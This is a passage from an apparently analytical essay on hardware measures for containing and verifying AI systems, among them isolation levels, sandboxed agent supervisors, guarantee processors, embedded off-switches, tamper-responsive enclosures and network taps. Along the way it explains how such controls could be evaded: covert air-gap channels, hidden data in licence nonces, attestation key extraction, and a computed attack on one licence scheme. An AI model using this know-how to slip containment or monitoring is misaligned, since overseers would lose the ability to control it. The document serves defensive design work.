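Guillotine has six levels of isolation. The model runs normally at the first and with extra restrictions at the second. At the third, it loses all its ports, but its cores stay on so that the hypervisor can examine them. The fourth level switches off all the cores and disconnects the cables, and the fifth damages the cables so that someone has to replace them. At the sixth, fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the installation.

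Seven administrators control these levels. Tightening the isolation takes three votes, and relaxing it takes five. An attacker who corrupted four administrators could not relax the isolation, and the other three could still vote to tighten it. The drawback is that any three administrators can shut the system down.

The cable cutters act only on a command from a control console that runs software, so they are not interlocks in the strict sense, and Leveson's criticism of hardware backups under software control applies to them. As a partial remedy, the hypervisor cores and the console exchange regular signals, and the system goes offline if the signals stop. This protects against a console that crashes, but not one that keeps sending signals after an attacker has taken it over.

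### Airlock: a working system on one chip

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a working version of this design, built in response to incidents in which AI agents had escaped from containers and virtual machines. AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with software tools.

Airlock runs the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another. Both are confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the host computer's operating system. The agent's virtual machine has no usable network card or disk. It sends network and file requests through shared memory to the supervisor, which checks them against a policy and carries out those it allows. The agent receives only fake passwords and access keys, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones when it forwards a request to an approved address.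 The agent therefore can't reveal the real ones unless a remote server accidentally sends them back.

Requests follow almost the same path as in Guillotine, but both virtual machines share one chip. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still signal to a hostile host through timing or competition for shared parts. The trusted computing base is also large because the supervisor's virtual machine contains the whole Linux kernel, although the change to the chip's firmware adds only 629 lines of code. No commercial processor with the necessary Arm security feature was available, so the researchers measured performance on a small development board that imitates the feature in software. These measurements therefore provide little evidence of how well the isolation would withstand an attack.

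Passing data through the supervisor reduced throughput by 51 to 70 percent, to between 4.1 and 13.5 gigabits per second, but the average completion time across 12 agent tasks rose by only 7 percent, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. The agent spent most of that time waiting for the model, which ran on OpenAI's servers. Airlock thus isolates an agent's tools and files, not the neural network itself. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest moving the supervisor's checks to a data-processing unit, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. This would restore some of Guillotine's physical separation. Nvidia promotes the approach under the name Sentry.

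### Data rates inside an AI server

Guillotine requires the hypervisor to be able to monitor every exchange between the model and a device as it happens, and it treats graphics processors as devices. But a large model runs on several accelerators, which constantly exchange intermediate results over direct links. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, introduced in 2024, can send about 0.9 terabytes per second to others in the same server. With eight accelerators, the traffic can reach

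8 × 0.9 = 7.2 terabytes per second.

A large server processor reads its main memory at roughly 0.6 terabytes per second, so reading this traffic once would take 12 of them. Even if all the data reached a single processor with 128 cores running at 4 GHz, each core would have one clock cycle for every 14 bytes. The links do not always run at full speed, but one processor could not read even a tenth of the maximum. Airlock's fastest transfer, 13.5 gigabits (about 1.7 gigabytes) per second, was more than 4,000 times slower than the links' maximum, although it ran on a development board and a server would be much faster.

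Far less data has to leave the server. If the model produces 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second, at four bytes each, its output is 80 kilobytes per second, or one 90-millionth of what the links can carry. A supervising processor could examine all of it, so a more practical design would treat the eight accelerators as one compartment and supervise everything that enters or leaves it. Inside the compartment, the supervisor could check some things less often or leave them to dedicated circuits. The table assumes that each transfer between accelerators carries 256 bytes and that each accelerator has 190 gigabytes of memory.

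| What to check | Amount | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Text leaving the server | 80 kilobytes per second | Supervising processor, all of it |
| Program code | Once, when it loads | Supervising processor, followed by a hardware lock |
| Destination of each transfer | 28 billion transfers per second | Fixed circuits on each link |
| Contents of transfers | 7.2 terabytes per second | Samples only |
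| All accelerator memory | 1.5 terabytes per inspection | Supervising processor, with the accelerators paused |

A circuit can very quickly check whether a transfer's destination is within a permitted range, much as a network switch reads the address on each packet, but it can't determine whether the contents are harmful.

Sampling one transfer in 1,000 reduces the load to 7.2 gigabytes per second, which one processor could handle. A single forbidden transfer would then escape inspection 99.9 percent of the time. But if a program needed 5,000 forbidden transfers, the chance that all would escape is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. Sampling is therefore better at catching large thefts of data than short messages, and it works only if the inspector recognises a forbidden transfer when it inspects one.

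Reading all the accelerators' memory at 0.6 terabytes per second takes about 2.5 seconds. Doing this every ten minutes would take 0.4 percent of the server's time, if the connections to the accelerators were fast enough. The supervisor would not observe what the accelerators were computing between inspections.

Models that run on several servers are harder to supervise. Eight accelerators, each with a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection, can send 0.4 terabytes per second out of the server. One processor could barely read this much data and would have little time to analyse it. The designers would have to extend the compartment to cover several servers and the network between them, which would leave more equipment unsupervised.

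### Watchdogs between the processor and its devices

*Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, 2021) proposes a smaller change to existing computers. The main processor would stay, and separate security processors, called watchdogs, would be added to the data bus that connects it to other components. Owners could fit some watchdogs to existing computers as cables or connectors. The paper reports no prototype.

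One watchdog protects the drive that stores programs. It computes a hash of each program file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and blocks any program whose hash is not on an approved list. This check adds little overhead because it runs only when a program is saved or loaded. However, a matching hash shows only that the file is the approved version, which may still be dangerous. A second watchdog controls access to users' documents, and a third looks for suspicious network traffic. A fourth freezes the main processor for about a millisecond and searches its cache and memory for altered programs.

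Each watchdog keeps its instructions and its data on physically separate paths, so data from the main processor can never run as a program on the watchdog. This rules out one common kind of attack, but a bug in the watchdog's own instructions could still make it approve a cleverly malformed file.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy argue that published proofs that a superintelligence can't be contained do not apply to this kind of protection. They read those proofs as assuming that the protection is part of the AI's code and that safety requires predicting what the AI will do. A watchdog can block an attempt to overwrite a protected file when it happens, so it doesn't have to predict whether a program will ever try. This argument is good for limits with a clear physical definition, but weaker when the forbidden action is "harming someone", because the watchdog must still detect harm when it occurs.

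They also claim that no software on the main processor could bypass the data bus. That may be true of the route to the drive, but a program already in memory can generate new instructions without using the drive. Only the fourth watchdog could detect these instructions, and not until it next froze the processor. Guillotine's lock on executable memory would prevent them from running, but it requires a newly designed processor.

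### Limits on a robot's speed and force

An AI that controls a robot can do damage through the commands it is allowed to send. *Governable AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which only one trusted enforcement module could use the control port for a machine's actuators, the parts that move it. A rule in the Linux kernel refused access to every other program, even one with full administrator rights. When a test program called "malicious_ai" tried to open the port, the kernel blocked it and recorded the attempt. But the rule is software, so a program that took over the kernel could remove it.

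*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes physical limits on a robot's speed, force and reach that do not depend on its software. Young compares these limits to a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too high regardless of what the software commanded.

Young's case for physical limits rests partly on a claim about written rules. Let O be what actually counts as harm and S the specification given to the AI. H(O) measures the uncertainty about O, and the mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's claim is that, for any ambiguous concept,

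I(O; S) < H(O).

By definition, I(O; S) equals H(O) minus the uncertainty that remains once the specification is known, so the inequality holds exactly when the specification leaves some cases open. A specification of a concept like harm very plausibly does, but the inequality is closer to a restatement of that assumption than to a proof of it. Young also proves that a simplified form of checking whether an AI has understood its instructions is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case, though many cases that arise in practice could still be easy. Even without these results, speed is much easier to measure than harm.

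Young's paper is a short research plan that does not include a circuit or a test, but a simple electric motor illustrates how such a limit could work. Ignoring friction, the motor's torque is k × I, where I is the current and k is a constant of the motor. Its top speed without a load is V / k, where V is the supply voltage. Suppose that k is 0.1, the power supply delivers 24 volts, and a separate circuit limits the current to 5 amperes. The motor can then produce at most 0.5 newton-metres of torque and 240 radians per second. A gearbox with a ratio of 100 to 1 turns this into 50 newton-metres and 2.4 radians per second. At the end of a half-metre arm, the limits are

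50 / 0.5 = 100 newtons and 2.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 metres per second.

No program can exceed these limits by sending a different command to the motor. But gravity can still make a falling arm move faster, and the speeds of several joints can add up. The limits also don't depend on what the arm is holding or touching. A force of 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram object, is enough for the arm to open a gas valve or injure someone with a knife.

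## Trusted security chips and tamper-detecting enclosures

Guillotine and the watchdogs protect against the program running on a computer, and they assume that the computer's owner wants the protection to work. An owner who wants to evade a limit can open the case and bypass or replace the part that enforces it. This matters if a government restricts how companies use AI chips, or if two rival governments agree to restrict themselves. One strategy is to leave the fast AI chip untrusted and attach a small device that all sides can trust, under a cover that reveals or responds to any attempt to open it. Outsiders can hardly check a chip like Nvidia's H100 accelerator, which has 80 billion transistors and a secret design, but the attached device could be much smaller and have a published design.

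### The guarantee processor

The most detailed version of this strategy is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which began as Dalrymple's idea. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for ARIA, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip, or a group of them, into an enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors how the chip is used. The owner could use this processor to prove to outsiders, for example, that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. The processor could also enforce rules by blocking work that breaks them.

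The guarantee processor's location determines what it can observe. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, built-in performance counters and power use as possible sources of evidence. They favour placing the processor on the only path by which data and instructions enter and leave the accelerator, where it can work without access to the accelerator's internals. They call this an interlock, although it runs software, unlike the switch in the X-ray cabinet's door. From there the processor can hold back any transfer. It can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved accelerators can read it, which limits how many chips can work together on one model.

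Encryption has a cost that depends on how much data passes that point. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations per byte, and an H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. Encrypting the 900 gigabytes per second that its direct links to other accelerators can carry would take the equivalent of

900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4 percent

of that capacity. The figure is about 11 percent for the traffic to its memory and 0.5 percent for the slower connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider the network card the most promising place for outside developers to start. A card from another manufacturer can replace it, and it can read the accelerator's memory directly. But it does not handle the direct links inside a server, so it observes less than a processor built into the accelerator would.

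### Counting the operations behind a model

One such rule could limit the computation that goes into a single model. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each accelerator keeps a single total and adds any total that arrives with new data, A counts its own 2,000 operations twice. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor keep a separate count for every accelerator that contributed. When data arrives with a log attached, the receiver compares the log's counts with its own and keeps the larger one for each accelerator.

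| Step | Single total | Log with separate entries |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | 2,000 at A | A: 2,000 |
| B receives the result and performs 1,000 | 3,000 at B | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | 5,000 at A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

The separate entries add up to 3,000, the correct number. A log covering a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data accelerators normally exchange.

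A developer could still cheat by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a new run as "training data", which would reset the operation count to zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect large inputs and sign a hash of them, or that the system delay unexplained inputs for months. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, training a model that needs 10²⁷ operations would take ten runs and more than two years.

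The scheme also needs a trustworthy count of each accelerator's operations. The guarantee processor could recompute a random sample of the results. To keep up with one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, it would need about half a percent of the chip's computing power.

Counting operations is one of the easier tasks for a processor monitoring a chip. Petrie and colleagues point out that searching a computer system for weaknesses requires the same computation whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. The monitoring processor therefore could not distinguish between the two purposes.

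### Attestation and the sealed enclosure

A guarantee processor reports to outsiders through attestation, a signed statement from a device about its hardware and the software it is running. The device signs the statement with a private key that never leaves it, and the device's maker publishes the matching public key.

1. A verifier sends the device a fresh random number.
2. The device computes a hash of its software and signs the hash together with the number.
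3. The verifier checks the signature with the public key and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

The random number stops the device from sending a statement recorded before someone changed the software. All of this relies on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign the approved hash on a computer that runs different software.

The enclosure protects the keys. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one responds immediately to tampering. A common design embeds a fine conducting mesh in the walls. If a drill cuts or bends the mesh, its resistance or capacitance changes, which triggers a circuit that erases the keys. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and sudden temperature changes, and a battery powers the sensors and the circuit when the main power is off. Petrie and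 colleagues keep the erasing circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

A device without its key can no longer attest, so the verifier soon notices that the device's regular reports have stopped. This is enough to detect cheating, but an accelerator can still train models without a key, so a system meant to prevent forbidden use must also disable the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that send a destructive voltage through the chip, tiny fuses spread across it, and a more experimental layer of nanothermite, which burns hot enough to destroy the circuits.

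A device can instead derive the key from small irregularities in the mesh itself, which then serves as a physically unclonable function. Drilling changes the irregularities, so the device can no longer reproduce the key. This needs no battery, but producing the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. The key also passes through ordinary circuits whenever the device uses it, and an attacker with the right instruments might read it there.

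AI hardware is harder to seal than a bank's security module. One Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let cooling air or liquid through its wall without leaving room for a probe. Repairs are also a problem, because if technicians can open an enclosure, attackers can too. If each accelerator had a 5 percent chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with eight would have about a 34 percent chance of at least one failure, and an enclosure with 72 would have about a 97 percent chance. Large enclosures would therefore need spare accelerators inside and a network that can work around the failed ones.

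### Who can change the rules

Petrie and Aarne propose that a guarantee processor accept new rules only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed them, such as three of five governments. An owner could avoid a new rule by not installing it, so the processor would also need a licence that expires, perhaps every three months, and names the oldest version of the rules still allowed. The accelerator would stop without a valid licence. A shorter licence period would bring new rules into force sooner but give the owner more work.

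An update can also change who approves later updates, which raises the same problem as the top-level meta-contract in Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme. Dalrymple's original idea was a permanent bottom layer that would prevent abuse by rejecting certain future rules, such as one that made the devices report to a government. Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, concluded that early versions most likely can't do this, because someone would have to formally define terms such as "back door" and the layer enforcing the definition could never be repaired.

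They set aside other parts of the original idea for now. In that idea, the device checked every rule itself, so no authority needed to know where the chips were. But nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a device to check, and nobody could justify so much trust in an enclosure that has never been widely used. Early versions would need physical inspections, which require a register of chips and their owners. Petrie and Aarne also say that automatically checking what a large group of accelerators has computed needs significant research.

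Time is another obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new accelerators with a built-in guarantee processor would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones from leading AI work, counted from when manufacturers begin. Their target for deployment is 2027, so they pay much attention to parts that could be added to existing machines.

### Thousands of switches in one chip

An enclosure with one guarantee processor gives an attacker a single target. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" through the accelerator. Each block controls a circuit the chip needs, such as one that adds numbers or routes data.

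1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its part of the chip does nothing.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and sends it out through the chip's owner to an authority.
3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring and, if it is valid, raises the allowance.
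5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working again.

The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room. The nonce prevents the owner from using a licence twice. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day for five years, would use about 3.7 trillion licences. (Petrie's paper gives ten times as many, apparently through a slip in multiplication.) The chance that a new nonce matches any of them is about

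3.7 × 10¹² / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁶.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100.

The large number of blocks is meant to defeat physical attacks. An attacker with a focused ion beam, which can cut and redraw individual connections, would have to alter most of the blocks without harming the working circuits beside them. If each alteration succeeded 99 percent of the time, an attacker who had to make 1,000 of them would succeed on only about one chip in 23,000. Petrie mainly aims to stop a well-funded secret project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, and resisting a government is a more ambitious goal.

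Adding more blocks does not protect against a weakness they all share. A stolen signing key or an error in the circuit's logic would let an attacker open every block at once. Petrie therefore recommends putting several independent block designs on each chip and using a signing key that requires several parties to act together. If every design controls something essential, an attacker has to defeat them all, but a fault in any one of them can also stop a legitimate owner's chip. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop working permanently.

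The off-switch comes close to enforcing two limits that Tegmark and Omohundro want from compliant hardware: AI that expires unless someone renews it, and AI throttled to a set amount of computation. An authority can make a chip expire by issuing no more licences, or throttle it by issuing small ones. But the allowance counts operations, not time, so an owner could leave licensed chips idle and save up their allowances for one large run. Petrie and Aarne mention this risk for counter-based licences and suggest requiring usage reports.

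The off-switch does not examine the program, unlike a chip that checks proofs before running one, so a dangerous AI on a licensed chip runs as fast as a harmless one. Licensing also opens a small channel out of an isolated data centre, since each round of requests carries about 10 kilobytes of nonces. An encrypted message looks as random as a nonce, so a program that could tamper with the requests might send out about 300 encryption keys per round.

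### What tests have found

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, summarise a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers. They call this kind of scheme "offline licensing". Protection against physical attack, possibly by governments, is one of the unsolved problems they list.

Public evidence about the best enclosures is limited. Petrie and Aarne found four products, made by IBM and Private Machines, with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic devices. They knew of no public break of any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. But the makers publish little about their defences, which gives outside researchers less to work with and makes the lack of known breaks weaker evidence of security. Another type of enclosure measures how radio waves travel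 inside it and detects when an object changes the pattern. The published detection tests of one prototype used only metal probes, so it is unclear how well it would detect plastic or ceramic ones. Petrie and Aarne expect that governments can probably defeat the best current enclosures. They could not estimate the cost per device, which would determine how many an attacker could afford to open.

Researchers have tested commercial confidential computing much more openly. In this technology, which Airlock also relies on, the processor encrypts a program's memory and attests to the software it has loaded. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham presented Battering RAM, an attack that used a device costing about $50, placed between the processor and its memory, to defeat Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory. Later that year, researchers in the United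 States presented TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD servers with the newer DDR5 memory. With stolen attestation keys, an attacker can make an unprotected machine appear protected. TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing for accelerators, which relies on attestation by the server's main processor. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist such physical attacks.

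A program inside the server could not carry out these attacks by itself, because they need someone with physical access to the machine. They therefore mainly threaten agreements in which the hardware's owner is the suspected cheater. They are also a reason to put the accelerator's memory inside the enclosure, as the flexHEG design does, so that nobody can insert a device without first breaching the enclosure.

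### Taps and guards in place of trusted chips

Rival governments might never agree that any chip is trustworthy, since its manufacturer could have altered it before delivery. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya advises against seeking such agreement and proposes monitoring the cables and guarding the building instead. The draft quotes a review from nuclear arms control, a field that has worked on the problem for three decades, which found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

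Suppose that country V wants to check a data centre in country P.

1. Glass fibre splitters copy all the traffic that enters and leaves a group of a few hundred accelerators. A simple device without software, called a network tap, computes hashes of this traffic.
2. Only the hashes go to V. P receives a copy of everything the tap sends and recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else. P also keeps the original data.
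3. Later, V picks some of the hashes at random, and P has to supply the data behind them. P can't substitute other data, because its hashes would not match.
4. The data goes to an isolated room inside P's data centre. At least three computers, trusted respectively by P, V and a third party, repeat the computation and check whether it followed the rules. A result leaves the room only if all three agree.

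Each country has to trust only its own computer. The parts that both must trust are simple, such as fibre splitters, and inspectors can examine them under a microscope. Heavy computation can run on untrusted accelerators. The small trusted computer gives them the inputs but withholds the answer that P claimed, so they can't fake a match.

Random checks are enough because P wants to avoid being caught even once. If a fraction *p* of the records breaks the rules, the chance that *n* checks include at least one of them is

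1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one record in 1,000 is bad, checking 3,000 random records gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad one, however large the data centre is. This assumes that the checking software recognises a violation, and it is much easier to recognise an unapproved model than a forbidden use of an approved one.

Cankaya's system could use existing accelerators and parts already on sale, so deployment might take months instead of years. But repeating a computation exactly requires P to record details such as how many requests the accelerators processed together, because these affect rounding errors. P must also be unable to send data that bypasses the taps, for instance by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to limit such channels to less than a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. Even one kilobit per second carries about 31 tokens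 per second, enough for a hidden conversation with a model. The draft describes no complete prototype and leaves many questions open, including how to install and power the taps securely.

The larger difference from flexHEG is that taps record violations but do not block them. A government that leaves the agreement can send the inspectors home and keep full use of its chips, whereas chips with off-switches would stop working when their licences ran out. For the same reason, taps would not contain an AI trying to escape, but would provide a reliable record of its messages after it had sent them.

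### If a signature scheme fails

All these systems depend on cryptography, and the licensing schemes depend above all on digital signatures. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so even correctly built products have them. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers.

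Nobody outside can therefore tell whether the announcement affects any particular security chip. But the consequences of a broken signature scheme are clear enough.

| What the device accepts | What a forger could do |
|---|---|
| Licence | Run accelerators without permission |
| Rule update | Replace the rules and the list of parties who approve later ones |
| Attestation | Make any computer appear to follow the rules |

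Requiring signatures from several parties would not help if they all used the same scheme, because the attacker could forge every signature. A perfect enclosure would not help either, because the attacker would not need to open it.

A scheme built into a chip's wiring can't be changed the way one in ordinary software can. Petrie wired in the public key so that nobody could replace it after manufacture, which also prevents anyone from repairing it. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had warned about this kind of hardware. According to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the agency singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in components from which a device's other security checks start. It said that buying them without quantum-resistant protection could lead to "persistent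 vulnerabilities" and expensive replacements. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* adds that such components may be impossible to update after purchase.

Even a device that accepts updates has to switch to a new signature scheme before a way to forge the old signatures becomes known. It recognises a genuine update by its signature, so an attacker who can forge that signature can send an update the device will accept. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

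Building a post-quantum scheme into the wiring would be an improvement, but it would not guarantee security for the life of the chip. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using the company's AI had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected. MeriTalk reports that on 30 November Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the US standards, though experts said it fell far short of breaking either one. Designers of security chips would be wise to assume that any single scheme may fail while the chips are still in use.

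Petrie proposes putting blocks with different schemes on the same chip, including some that use no cryptography. Each non-cryptographic block shares 10,000 secret random bits with the authority. Each nonce selects 50 of these bits, and a valid licence must contain their values. After 100 monthly licences, the owner knows at most half of the secret, so a typical nonce selects 25 bits the owner doesn't know. Guessing them takes about 2²⁵ attempts, or roughly a year at one per second.

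That estimate looks too optimistic, because it treats every nonce as typical. An owner who gets a fresh nonce by restarting the chip will sometimes receive one that asks mostly for known bits. Each requested bit is known with probability ½, and otherwise a guess is right half the time, so a guess at the whole licence succeeds with probability

(½ + ½ × ½)⁵⁰ = (¾)⁵⁰,

or about one in 1.8 million. At two seconds per attempt, this takes about six weeks on average. The weakness is easy to fix. With 20,000 secret bits and 100 per licence, the same attack would take about 200,000 years.

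The National Security Agency recommends isolating and monitoring systems that can't be repaired immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A data centre under inspection could follow that advice, but the advice is no use for a smuggled accelerator in an unknown building, which is the case the off-switch was designed for.

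## Physical effects that the formal model omits

A security chip can have sound cryptography and an intact enclosure and still fail because its circuits do something the designers' model leaves out. Omohundro thought engineers could constrain a purely digital system exactly but a physical one only probabilistically, since even a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a memory chip. He also expected a program trying to break its limits to make such failures more likely by pushing the hardware into unusual conditions.

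He still thought the hardware of 2013 was probably reliable enough for purely computational systems. A year later, the first public study of Rowhammer showed that an ordinary program could flip bits in most of the memory modules tested.

### Circuits that used more than their wiring

Two experiments in evolved electronics show how much a real circuit can differ from its diagram. Both used a genetic algorithm, which tests a population of random designs, combines and slightly alters the best ones, and repeats this many times. The experiments tested every design on physical hardware instead of in simulation.

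Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a chip with logic cells and connections that software can rearrange. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the input, but Thompson allowed only 100 cells and no clock. Each cell responds in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones oscillate. A computer loaded 50 designs onto the chip in turn, each described by 1,800 bits. It played each design ten half-second tones, scored the output and bred the next generation. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit showed no visible errors.

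Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones the circuit needed. It needed 32, including several with no connection through which they could affect the output. Holding one of these constant severely disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used the value it computed. Thompson suspected that the cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Someone with a logical model of this chip could validly prove that the value in that cell makes no difference to the output, but holding the cell constant would still disrupt the real circuit.

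The circuit also depended on the piece of silicon it had evolved on. When Thompson loaded it into another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, though another 100 generations produced a perfect circuit there. The original circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C it had been exposed to while evolving. A light bulb next to the chip or open windows on a cool evening were enough to cause errors.

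*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, but nobody could fully explain how the circuits worked. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected did not oscillate. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 percent, and some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

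Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, with the tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The scoring rule excluded frequencies up to 60 hertz so that hum from the 50-hertz mains supply would not count as success. The experimenters had foreseen interference from the mains but not from the computers, and lists of physical assumptions usually fail through this kind of omission.

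Neither algorithm used any knowledge of physics or was designed to defeat a model, so a capable adversary could presumably find such effects more efficiently. But unlike a program on an ordinary processor, the algorithms could rearrange the circuit itself and received a score after every trial. Thompson's experiment needed about 200,000 trials. A confined program can check whether it has flipped a bit in memory it can read, but it can't tell whether its radio signal has reached the next room unless it receives a reply. Designers can therefore make such searches harder by denying untrusted programs access to reconfigurable chips and to precise readings of temperature, voltage and power, although this helps less against effects that researchers have already published.

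### Signals from a machine with no network link

High-security sites often protect a computer with an air gap, meaning it has no wired or wireless connection to other networks. People still have to bring it data and software updates, usually on portable drives. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, spread to isolated computers on such drives. ProjectSauron, an espionage program discovered in 2016 after five years of use, smuggled data out in a part of the drive that Windows did not display. One drive can hold a terabyte, so operators need to supervise drives at least as carefully as they would a network cable.

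A program can also send data without a drive, by controlling the computer's physical side effects. In 2013 Michael Hanspach and Michael Goetz made laptops exchange data as nearly inaudible sound. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel then demonstrated many other methods. AirHopper (2014) used a computer's display signals to transmit to a phone's FM radio, BitWhisper (2015) sent data as heat between neighbouring computers, and PowerHammer (2018) sent data by varying a computer's power use. The table gives approximate results.

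| Signal | Rate | Receiver's position | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20 bits per second | Up to 20 metres away | 13 seconds |
| FM radio | 100 to 480 bits per second | 1 to 7 metres away | 0.5 to 2.6 seconds |
| Heat | 1 to 8 bits per hour | Up to 40 centimetres away | 1.3 to 11 days |
| Power use | 1,000 bits per second | On the computer's own power line | 0.3 seconds |
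| Power use | 10 bits per second | At the building's electrical panel | 26 seconds |

Each method requires a program on the sending computer and a cooperating receiver, which could be an infected phone in a visitor's pocket. A better receiver can pick up a weaker signal, so the distances are not firm limits. Near-field communication, the radio link in contactless cards, normally works over a few centimetres, but in 2018 researchers used it to send data up to 100 metres. Some methods can also carry data inwards. BitWhisper let two computers exchange messages, so an outsider could use such a channel to send instructions to a confined program.

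Claude Shannon's formula from 1948 gives the highest rate at which anyone can send data reliably through a noisy channel:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies used) in hertz, S is the power of the signal at the receiver and N is the power of the noise. Suppose that a shielded room leaks a signal with a bandwidth of 1 kilohertz and one hundredth of the power of the background noise. Then

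C = 1,000 × log₂(1.01) ≈ 14 bits per second.

This leak could expose a 256-bit key in 18 seconds, but a terabyte of model weights (8 × 10¹² bits) would take more than 17,000 years. Like the cache channels, it matters for keys and short messages but hardly for the weights.

For a weak signal, the formula simplifies to C ≈ 1.44 × B × S/N, so capacity falls in proportion to the signal. A metal enclosure that reduced the signal's power by another factor of a million would lower the rate to about 0.000014 bits per second. The key would then take nearly seven months to leak, so a key replaced every month would be obsolete before the receiver had all of it. A noise generator that raises N by the same factor has the same effect, provided the receiver can't predict the noise and subtract it.

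Filters on power cables reduce the bandwidth, but this may not be enough if the signal is strong. A filter that removes all variations faster than 1 hertz leaves a bandwidth of B = 1 hertz. A program that switches many accelerators on and off might still produce a signal with 100 times the power of the noise. The capacity would then be log₂(101) ≈ 6.7 bits per second, enough to leak the key in less than 40 seconds. The operator would also have to keep the power drawn from the grid constant, for example with batteries or a device that consumes whatever power the computers do not.

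Shannon's formula assumes that the noise is random and has a known average power. The value of S should be the strongest signal that any program could produce. Measuring the emissions of ordinary software does not provide this value, since a hostile program might turn part of the machine into an aerial, as the evolved circuits did. In GSMem, another Ben-Gurion demonstration, a program made a computer's memory bus transmit on mobile phone frequencies. A safer method is to test the room by putting a transmitter of known power inside, measuring how much of the signal gets out, and assuming that a program could radiate all the power the computer consumes. This gives an estimate rather than a proof, but it doesn't depend on guessing what the program will do.

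### Memory errors that programs can cause

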